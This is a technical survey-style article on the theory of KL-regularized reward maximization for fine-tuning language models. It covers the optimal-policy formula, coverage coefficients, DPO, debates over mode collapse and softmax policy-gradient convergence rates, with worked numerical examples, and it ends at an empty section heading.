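# Theory of KL-regularized reward maximization for language models

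## The objective and its terms

KL-regularized reward maximization is a method for fine-tuning language models. Developers take a model that already writes fluently, score its answers with a numerical reward, and adjust the model to raise the average reward. They also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, in proportion to a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. Developers then applied it to mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong. Theorists study the best trade-off between reward and distance, how much data and computation it takes to get near that trade-off, and how much the penalty helps when the reward is wrong.

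### Whole responses as single actions

This theory treats a language model as a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A real model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Most theorems ignore individual tokens and assume that, in each round, the policy receives a prompt, picks one complete response and gets one reward, which ends the round. Statisticians call this setup a contextual bandit.

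Treating a whole response as one action loses little statistically. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the state halfway through a response is just the text so far, and each new token changes it predictably, so the learner has no dynamics to discover. The difficulties are computational. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100, too many for any algorithm to list. Small differences also multiply: a policy that makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely makes the whole response nearly 14,000 times as likely. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that exploring token by token can avoid part of this exponential growth, but only under additional assumptions about the model. The bandit view also doesn't allow partial credit within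 a response, and it is a poor fit when a search engine or another tool inserts text midway, because the policy then no longer determines what comes next.

### Rewards and preferences

The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is the quantity one wants maximized. A training run often has only a proxy reward $\hat r(x,y)$, which a reward model (usually another neural network) computes. In RLHF, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model has to explain their choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model:

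$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that people prefer each with probability 50%. When one answer's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people prefer it with probability 73%. Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood then amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding any constant to all rewards for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows. This ambiguity does not matter below, since the constant changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. A stronger restriction is that the model excludes cycles, in which people prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

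The proxy can be accurate on responses like those in its training data and wrong on others. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the usual mismatch, in which the preference data come from earlier policies but the reward model scores responses from the current policy during training.

### The penalty and the objective

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy. For one prompt, the divergence in the penalty is

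$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and the regularized objective, averaged over prompts, is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. One prompt with four responses is enough to try out the definitions in this section.

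| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Regularized optimum | Optimum ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.59 | 0.246 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.42 |

Here $\beta = 1/\ln 9 \approx 0.455$, chosen to give round numbers. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The next section derives this formula.

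KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective uses reverse KL, which puts the trained policy first, while forward KL puts the reference first. For the optimum in the table, the two are close (0.36 and 0.33). For a policy that always answers A, reverse KL is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, but forward KL is infinite because the reference still produces B, C and D while the new policy never does. Reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when a policy produces something the reference never would. Song and colleagues emphasize that estimating reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy in training, whereas samples collected once from the reference are enough for forward KL. In a training run, the reverse KL estimate is an average of sampled log-ratios $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which developers often clip because a few rare responses can dominate the average.

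### How training recipes use the penalty

Tang and colleagues credit the penalty in RLHF to Ziegler and co-workers (2019). Ouyang and co-workers (2022) popularized the surrounding pipeline, which starts with supervised fine-tuning, then trains a reward model, then runs reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Recipes from 2026 differ a good deal. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to one prompt and credits each by comparing its reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps the original arrangement, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen initial model. That reference is distinct from the slightly outdated copy of the policy that sampled the group, and a clipping rule deals with the lag between that copy and the current policy. *ReviewGuard*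 (2026), on models that assist peer review, also freezes its reference and sets the penalty coefficient to 0.1.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, drops both the penalty and the reference. The stated reason is that two models did not fit in the memory of the developers' two H100 processors, so this is hardly evidence that the penalty does nothing. In the controlled experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline has no pretrained model to stay near, and its penalty, with weight 0.04, keeps the policy close to the one that sampled the latest batch. Without that penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when reward was rare and came only at the end. This result concerns stable reuse of a batch rather than staying close to a good starting model. Other developers replace the reference during the run. *A Theory of Policy Optimization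 in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives ProRL and DeepSeek as examples and analyses such resets as a method. A theorem about one fixed reference therefore applies directly to some current training methods and only partly to others.

### What counts as success

Papers on this objective often report rates that measure different things, so the rates can't be compared directly even when they look alike. Three policies for the table's prompt show how much the measures can differ.

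| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference | Regularized objective | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Regularized optimum | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The regularized gap is $\max_{\pi'} J_\beta(\pi')-J_\beta(\pi)$, the shortfall from the best attainable objective. At some values of beta, the policy that always gives the best answer has a larger gap than the untrained reference. At beta = 0.1, however, that policy has a gap of only 0.002, while the reference has one of 0.52. Because the gap depends on beta, bounds on it at different values of beta are bounds on different quantities. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) note this dependence in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*.

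Huang and colleagues use plain expected reward instead, and compare a policy with the best that any policy could earn. A bound on the regularized gap does carry over to this yardstick, at a price. Take as a comparison the policy that samples from the reference but keeps only the best responses. Its KL divergence for a prompt is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference's probability of giving a best response. A policy with regularized gap epsilon must match this comparison policy's objective to within epsilon, and its reward is at least its objective, so its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most

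$$\epsilon+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log(1/p)\big].$$

With beta = 0.1, the second term in the example is 0.23 no matter how small epsilon becomes. The bound is crude, but it explains why beta shrinks along with the target accuracy in results about plain reward. When the reward in the objective is a proxy, neither measure gives any information about true reward unless one also controls the proxy's error.

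Regret is the sum of the gaps of all the policies the learner uses during learning, so unlike a guarantee for the final policy, it counts bad experiments. Usage varies here too. Foster and colleagues use "regret" to mean the regularized gap of one final policy.

Sample complexity measures how much data a learner needs. Foster and colleagues count reward queries separately from responses drawn from the model. They prove that when the reference model rarely produces good responses, a learner can reduce the number of reward queries but cannot, in general, avoid drawing many samples. The number of gradient steps is a separate measure. A learner with exact gradients needs no samples but may still need a very large number of steps.

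### Data, model classes and notation

Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, typically of responses sampled from the reference policy. Online methods sample new responses from the current policy and obtain feedback on them. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls a method hybrid if it begins with a fixed dataset and then also collects new feedback. Song and colleagues use the terms differently. Their online method samples new responses but learns its reward model from a fixed set of comparisons, with no new labels. Their hybrid method adds new unlabelled samples to a fixed preference dataset, only to estimate the KL term. Papers therefore differ on whether "online" requires new feedback or only new responses.

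Nearly all the sample bounds assume realizability, meaning that the learner's set of reward functions contains the true one, or its set of policies contains the regularized optimum. For an infinite set of functions, the bounds usually depend on the logarithm of the covering number $N(\epsilon)$, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the set is within $\epsilon$ of one of them at every prompt and response. For rewards linear in $d$ features, $\log N(\epsilon)$ grows like $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so twice as many features require roughly twice as much data.

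In rates, $O(f)$ means at most a constant times $f$, $\Omega(f)$ means at least a constant times $f$, and $\Theta(f)$ means both. A tilde, as in $\tilde O(f)$, means that logarithmic factors are omitted. Many papers write $\eta=1/\beta$, so a sample complexity of order $\eta/\epsilon$ in their notation is of order $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ here, and it grows as the penalty weakens.

### Four measures of coverage

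A learner can only judge responses that resemble something in its data. A coverage coefficient measures how well the data meets this requirement, and larger values mean worse coverage. The choice of definition matters because theorems with the same rate in epsilon can require very different coverage assumptions.

All-policy concentrability is the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all prompts, all responses and all policies under consideration. If every possible policy is included, one of them always answers D, a worthless response that the reference gives with probability 0.01, so the all-policy concentrability in the example is 1/0.01 = 100. Single-policy concentrability takes the same maximum for the optimal policy alone, which gives 3.75, at response A. This value depends on beta and rises to 9.8 when beta is 0.1, because the optimal policy then almost always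 answers A.

Both have a second version based on errors instead of probabilities. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues divide the squared difference between two candidate reward functions at one response by its average over the reference's responses, and take the largest value this ratio can have for any such pair. If the reward functions are unrestricted, that value is one divided by the response's reference probability. The all-policy version takes the maximum over responses, which is again 100, and the single-policy version takes the average over the optimal policy, which is 5.8. The error-based versions are more useful when the reward functions have structure. With $d$ linear features, a well-spread reference can keep the value near $d$ even if there are billions of responses, because learning about one response also gives information about others.

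KL-ball coverage lies between the two extremes. It is the largest probability ratio among policies whose average KL divergence from the reference stays below some radius. For a radius of 0.36, the KL divergence of the table's optimum from the reference, the worst policy puts probability 0.178 on D and divides the rest as the reference does, so the coverage is 17.8. At a radius of 2.30, large enough to include the policy that always answers A, the coverage is about 64. Song and colleagues, who rely on this condition, warn that although a finite radius guarantees a finite ratio, that ratio can be exponentially large. The radius also limits only an average over prompts, so a policy may concentrate all of its divergence on one rare prompt.

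Response coverage, in the definition by Huang and colleagues, is

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt $x$. It is the expected number of draws before a best response turns up, averaged over prompts. In the example it is 10 for the reference. A second, equally frequent prompt on which the reference gives a best response half the time would bring the average to 6. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had used an earlier form, in which the model's own log-probability served as the reward.

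Response coverage is defined without beta and can be computed for any policy, so it can track a model through training. On a single prompt, it matches single-policy concentrability as the penalty vanishes, and both equal 10 in the example. Over many prompts the two can differ, because concentrability uses the worst prompt and response coverage averages over prompts. Suppose the reference policy produces the best response to one prompt with probability one in a million, and that prompt makes up a millionth of the traffic. Concentrability is then at least a million, but the prompt adds only about 1 to response coverage.

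## The exact optimal policy (2006–2025)

For a known reward and a fixed reference policy, one formula gives the policy that maximizes the regularized objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The normalizer $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the maximum value for the prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Control theorists had versions of this result long before anyone used it to fine-tune language models.

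### Derivation and the gap identity

Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The reward term and the penalty are both averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

By the definition of $\pi^*$, the last denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Substituting this and pulling out the constant gives

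$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer, its value is $\beta\log Z$, and every other policy falls short by exactly

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof. Zhao instead uses a Lagrange multiplier, which finds the optimum but doesn't by itself show how much other policies lose. Over many prompts, a policy's regularized reward falls short of the optimum by beta times its average KL divergence from the optimal policy. The penalty instead uses the policy's divergence from the reference policy.

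*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) points out that getting within $\epsilon$ of the best value is therefore the same as getting within a KL divergence of $\epsilon/\beta$ from the optimal distribution. With $\beta = 0.25$, a value gap of 0.01 means a KL divergence of 0.04. By Pinsker's inequality, such a policy differs from the optimal one by at most about 14 percentage points in the probability of any event. With $\beta = 0.001$, the same gap means a divergence of 10, which is too large for the inequality to give a useful bound.

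The identity holds even if the network can't represent $\pi^*$. The best policy within reach is then the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has a poor, a fair and a good answer, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy assigns them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1, $e^2\approx 7.39$ and $e^4\approx 54.6$. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, and dividing by their sum, $Z\approx 2.111$, gives the optimal policy.

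| Beta | Poor | Fair | Good | Expected reward | KL to reference | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.02 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.161 | 0.12 | 0.099 |
| 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.416 | 0.92 | 0.187 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 4.22 | 0.546 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 | 4.60 | 0.770 |

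The gap identity is easy to check here. At beta = 0.25, the reference has a value of 0.055, which is 0.132 below the optimum. Its divergence from the optimal policy is 0.527 nats, and multiplying that by beta also gives 0.132.

As beta grows, the optimal value falls toward the reference's average reward of 0.055, and as beta shrinks, it rises toward the maximum reward of 1. Most of the change happens over a narrow range of beta. As beta shrinks, the good answer becomes more likely than the fair one at beta = 0.228 and more likely than the poor one at 0.222. In general, two answers are equally likely when beta equals their reward difference divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities.

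### The optimal policy, token by token

The formula also determines the optimal probability of each token. For a partial response $s$ (the prompt and the tokens so far), define the soft value

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{c}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid s)\,e^{r(s,c)/\beta},$$

where $c$ runs over all ways to complete the response. For the bare prompt this is $\beta\log Z$, and for a finished response it is the reward. Grouping the completions by their next token $a$ gives

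$$e^{V(s)/\beta}=\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(V(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

When one multiplies the token probabilities of a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the original formula comes back.

Suppose the fair and good answers start with the same token and the poor answer starts with another. After the shared token, the reference policy's average reward is 0.55, but the soft value at beta = 0.25 is 0.62 because the optimal policy also shifts the later tokens toward higher reward. The optimal probability of the shared token is 0.57, up from 0.10 under the reference policy.

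The equation on the left is linear in $e^{V/\beta}$. Emanuel Todorov built his 2006 theory of linearly solvable control on this property. His controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, with a KL penalty for departing from the system's passive behaviour. The usual equation for an optimal value is nonlinear because it contains a maximum over actions, but with the KL penalty, the exponentiated value satisfies a linear equation. Language models fit Todorov's setting unusually well, since choosing a token is the same as choosing the next state. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart set out in his 2010 thesis, covers the case of a uniform reference. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy, so penalizing it is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

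The optimum remains hard to compute because the sum in the soft value runs over every completion. Sampling from the reference can estimate this sum, but rare responses may dominate it. In the example with beta = 0.1, the good answer makes up 94% of $Z\approx 235$, yet 100 samples miss it with probability 37%, in which case the estimate of $Z$ is about 14.

### The Bayesian reading

Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference derives the same solution as a problem in probability. It gives each step a binary variable marking whether the step was optimal, which is true with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Conditioning on all these variables being true yields a posterior distribution over behaviour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this interpretation to fine-tuning language models. The reference policy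 is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a search through a family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Their proof assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that rewards are never positive, so that $e^{r}$ is a valid probability. These assumptions lose little generality, since dividing the reward by $\beta$ and subtracting its maximum leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

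Rejection sampling illustrates this interpretation by drawing a response from the reference, accepting it with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, and drawing again if it is rejected. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. In the example with $\beta = 0.25$, the procedure accepts every good answer, 13.5% of fair ones and 1.8% of poor ones, and needs about 26 draws per accepted answer. Korbak and colleagues treat filters as a special case. If a response containing a curse word has reward minus infinity and every other response has reward zero, the posterior is the reference with the responses containing curse words removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

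Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this problem. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, even when the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. They add that related methods that minimize a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning also work well. The identity alone gives no reason to prefer the reinforcement learning or the Bayesian description, since both rank all policies identically. However, under the Bayesian description, the posterior may be the wrong target, or training may fail to reach it. The regularized gap measures only the second failure.

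The analogy is also looser than ordinary Bayesian inference because the developer chooses beta rather than inferring it from data. Halving beta has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies the Bayesian reading to alignment, notes that training approaches the posterior only as it converges. It adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. A run that stops early may not be close to the posterior for any beta.

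When the environment is random, maximizing the regularized objective can give a different policy from exact conditioning. Suppose a model can give a safe answer with reward 0.5 or call a tool that returns reward 1 with probability 0.1 and reward 0 otherwise. Conditioning on success also conditions on the tool's luck, so with beta = 0.1, exact conditioning values the call at $0.1\log(0.9+0.1e^{10})\approx 0.77$. The regularized objective keeps the tool's probabilities fixed and values the call at its average reward of 0.1, so its maximizer favors the safe answer. As Liu explains, the maximizer is a variational posterior that keeps the true dynamics, while the exact posterior is risk-seeking. The two agree when the model writes the entire response itself.

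### Reading the reward off the policy

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, people's preference between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference in reward, so the term cancels. In the example, the log-ratio is $\log(0.259/0.01)\approx 3.25$ for the good answer and $\log(0.426/0.9)\approx -0.75$ for the poor one. Multiplying their difference of about 4 by 0.25 recovers the reward difference of 1.

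Rafailov and co-workers (2023) built Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on this cancellation. DPO skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the preferences directly. It treats $\hat r_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward that the policy implies. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big).$$

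Any policy that gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for which $Z=1$. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO is maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model, parameterized by the policy instead of the reward. Zhao shows that a gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and that the step is smaller when the policy already ranks the two correctly by a wide margin.

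For a given difference in reward, beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, its reward is higher by 1. At beta = 0.1, the DPO policy must multiply the reference odds between the two answers by $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$. DPO's equivalence with reward maximization holds for the exact optimum, but DPO can fail when its data cover too few of the relevant responses.

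The inversion also works for single tokens, where $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $V(s,a)-V(s)$, the change in soft value when the model writes token $a$. A reward on the whole response thus determines how much credit each token gets, provided the policy is optimal.

### What the optimum can and cannot do

The optimal policy assigns zero probability to any answer to which the reference assigns zero probability, whatever the reward. Neural networks rarely assign exactly zero, so in practice most unlikely answers are still possible, and a small beta can make them likely if their reward is high enough. Suppose one answer has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. If the reference gives that answer with probability one in a million, the optimal policy gives it half the time at beta = 0.072. If the probability is one in a trillion, beta = 0.036 is enough. The formula allows this shift,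 but a learner that samples from the reference will almost never see the answer.

The optimal policy can't multiply a response's probability by more than $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, because $Z$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ and so is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. In the example with $\beta = 0.25$, this bound is 54.6 and the largest actual factor is 25.9. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the factor is also at most one divided by the response's reference probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, this second bound is 100 for the good answer, while the exponential bound is 22,000.

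For any two responses, the normalizer cancels from the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the reference odds survive unchanged at every beta.

### Does the objective cause mode collapse?

Models often produce less varied text after reinforcement learning, an effect called mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the target $\pi^*$ itself often concentrates on one kind of answer, so even perfect training would give little variety. A common explanation is instead that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", an intuition they trace to inflexible models. A single bell curve that minimizes reverse KL to a two-peaked target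 settles on one peak, but a flexible distribution can match both.

The odds formula supports them when rewards differ and the penalty is weak. At beta = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by about $10^{43}$. Even if that advantage is only noise in a reward model, the optimal policy chooses that response over the other almost every time.

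In the abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026 version), GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the objective itself, whatever algorithm optimizes it. Their case is weaker when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they usually do in mathematics. They count a policy as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. By that standard, if the reference favours one correct answer over another 15 to 1, the optimum counts as collapsed because the odds remain 15 to 1. But the optimum keeps all the variety that the reference had among correct answers, and the objective has only failed to make them more balanced. For example, if the reference gives the only two correct answers probabilities of 6% and 4%, the optimum approaches 60% and 40% as beta shrinks.

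Training can also cause collapse on its own, as an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with equal reward for either. With the ordinary penalty, at several values of beta, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, the likelier answer under the base model, and the rest settled on 2. When rewards are equal, the exact optimum never reverses the reference odds, so the runs that settled on 2 missed it. Sampling noise under a weak penalty is a plausible cause.

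As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the target. It uses the good response most likely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as an anchor $z$ and gives every other good response $y$ the reward $r(z)+\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. Substituting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ makes all good responses equally likely. In many MARA runs on the same task, the policy kept producing both numbers nearly equally often. MARA's correction is proportional to $\beta$, so a stronger pull is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the balanced target probably helped.

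The evidence from open-ended chat is less dramatic. GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many functionally distinct answers a model gave to each prompt. The base model averaged 4.01, and two ordinary reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88. These differences are well within the standard errors of about 0.25. Variety in wording rose, while variety in meaning fell slightly. MARA raised the count to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one.

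*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims the opposite, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, and derives this from the same formula. It argues that $\pi^*$ gives positive probability to every response that the reference can produce. This is true, but it ensures little variety because a positive probability can be tiny. In the table's last row, the poor answer keeps a probability of about two in ten million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. That fits the case of unequal rewards. When answers have equal rewards, however, expected reward doesn't depend on how a policy divides its probability among them, so maximizing it exactly favours none of them.

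Adding an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ to the KL penalty is a simpler way to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the resulting optimum, in which the reference probabilities are raised to the power $\beta/(\beta+\alpha)$. When $\alpha = \beta$, reference odds of 15 to 1 between two correct answers shrink to about 4 to 1. The bonus also flattens the distribution over bad answers, whereas MARA changes only the rewards of good ones.

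## Convergence with exact gradients (2020–2026)

Computing the optimal policy from its formula requires a sum over every possible response, so developers train language models with gradient steps. Most results on whether these steps reach the optimum are for an idealized policy that has a separate parameter for each response and is trained with exactly known rewards. In this setting, plain gradient ascent finds the best policy, though sometimes very slowly. With a KL penalty, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, and by a much larger factor with methods that correct for small probabilities.

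### Ascent without concavity

A softmax policy gives each response $y$ a number $\theta(y)$, its logit, and sets $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta(y)}$. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective concave in them. But training adjusts the logits, and neither objective is concave in those. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for expected reward, with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The expected rewards at logits (0, 0, 0) and (ln 9, ln 16, ln 25) average 0.5923, but the expected reward at the midpoint between them is 0.5917. If the function were concave, its value at the midpoint would be at least that average. Without concavity, gradient ascent might stall at a point that isn't a maximum.

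The gradient of expected reward with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta(y)}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A rare response gets only a weak push, however good it is. The whole gradient is also nearly flat when the policy's likely responses all earn about the same reward.

A Łojasiewicz inequality can replace concavity. It guarantees that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from optimal. If $y^*$ is the only best response, then

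$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\|\;\ge\;\pi(y^*)\,\big(r(y^*)-\bar r\big),$$

because the right-hand side is the gradient's component for $y^*$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its components. The last factor is the shortfall in expected reward, so the gradient can vanish only if the policy is optimal or the best response's probability approaches zero. Mei and colleagues show that the dependence on this probability is unavoidable. With rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities $2\epsilon$, $1/2-2\epsilon$ and $1/2$, the shortfall is nearly 1, but the gradient's length is at most $3\epsilon$.

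### How fast plain gradient ascent converges

For rewards between 0 and 1, a gradient step of size 2/5 raises expected reward by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Let $\delta_t$ be the shortfall after $t$ steps and $c$ the lowest probability that the best response has during training. The inequality above then gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2 t}.$$

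Mei and colleagues prove that $c$ is always positive. If the policy starts uniform over $K$ responses, $c$ is at least $1/K$ and the bound is $5K^2/t$. They also prove that the shortfall is eventually at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward margin between the best and second-best responses. So no analysis can improve on the order $1/t$.

Two runs on the three-action problem illustrate the role of $c$. Starting from probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it needs more than 7,000 steps just to escape a bad region. In the second run, the gradient for the action with reward 0.9 is initially over four times that for the action with reward 1, because the former is five times as likely. Once the action with reward 0.9 dominates, the average reward is near 0.9, and the best action is still rare and has an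 advantage of only about 0.1.

Mei and colleagues then add an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$, which penalizes KL divergence from a uniform reference. Their results also apply to other references, since

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\big[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]-\beta\log\pi(y).$$

A KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus with an adjusted reward, although that reward may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, which changes some constants. With step size $s\le 1/\beta$, each step multiplies the distance between the current and optimal logits (ignoring a shift common to all of them) by at most

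$$1-s\beta\,\min_y\pi(y).$$

The regularized optimum gives every response positive probability, so the smallest probability stays above a positive constant and the error shrinks geometrically (linear convergence). But this rate depends on the probability of the least likely response, even if that response is worthless, whereas the rate without a penalty depends on the probability of the best response.

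The two rates also concern different targets. The faster one is for convergence to the regularized optimum, which generally earns less than the maximum reward. To reach the maximum, Mei and colleagues consider training with the bonus and then switching it off. Their bound on the first phase grows like $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

### Natural policy gradient

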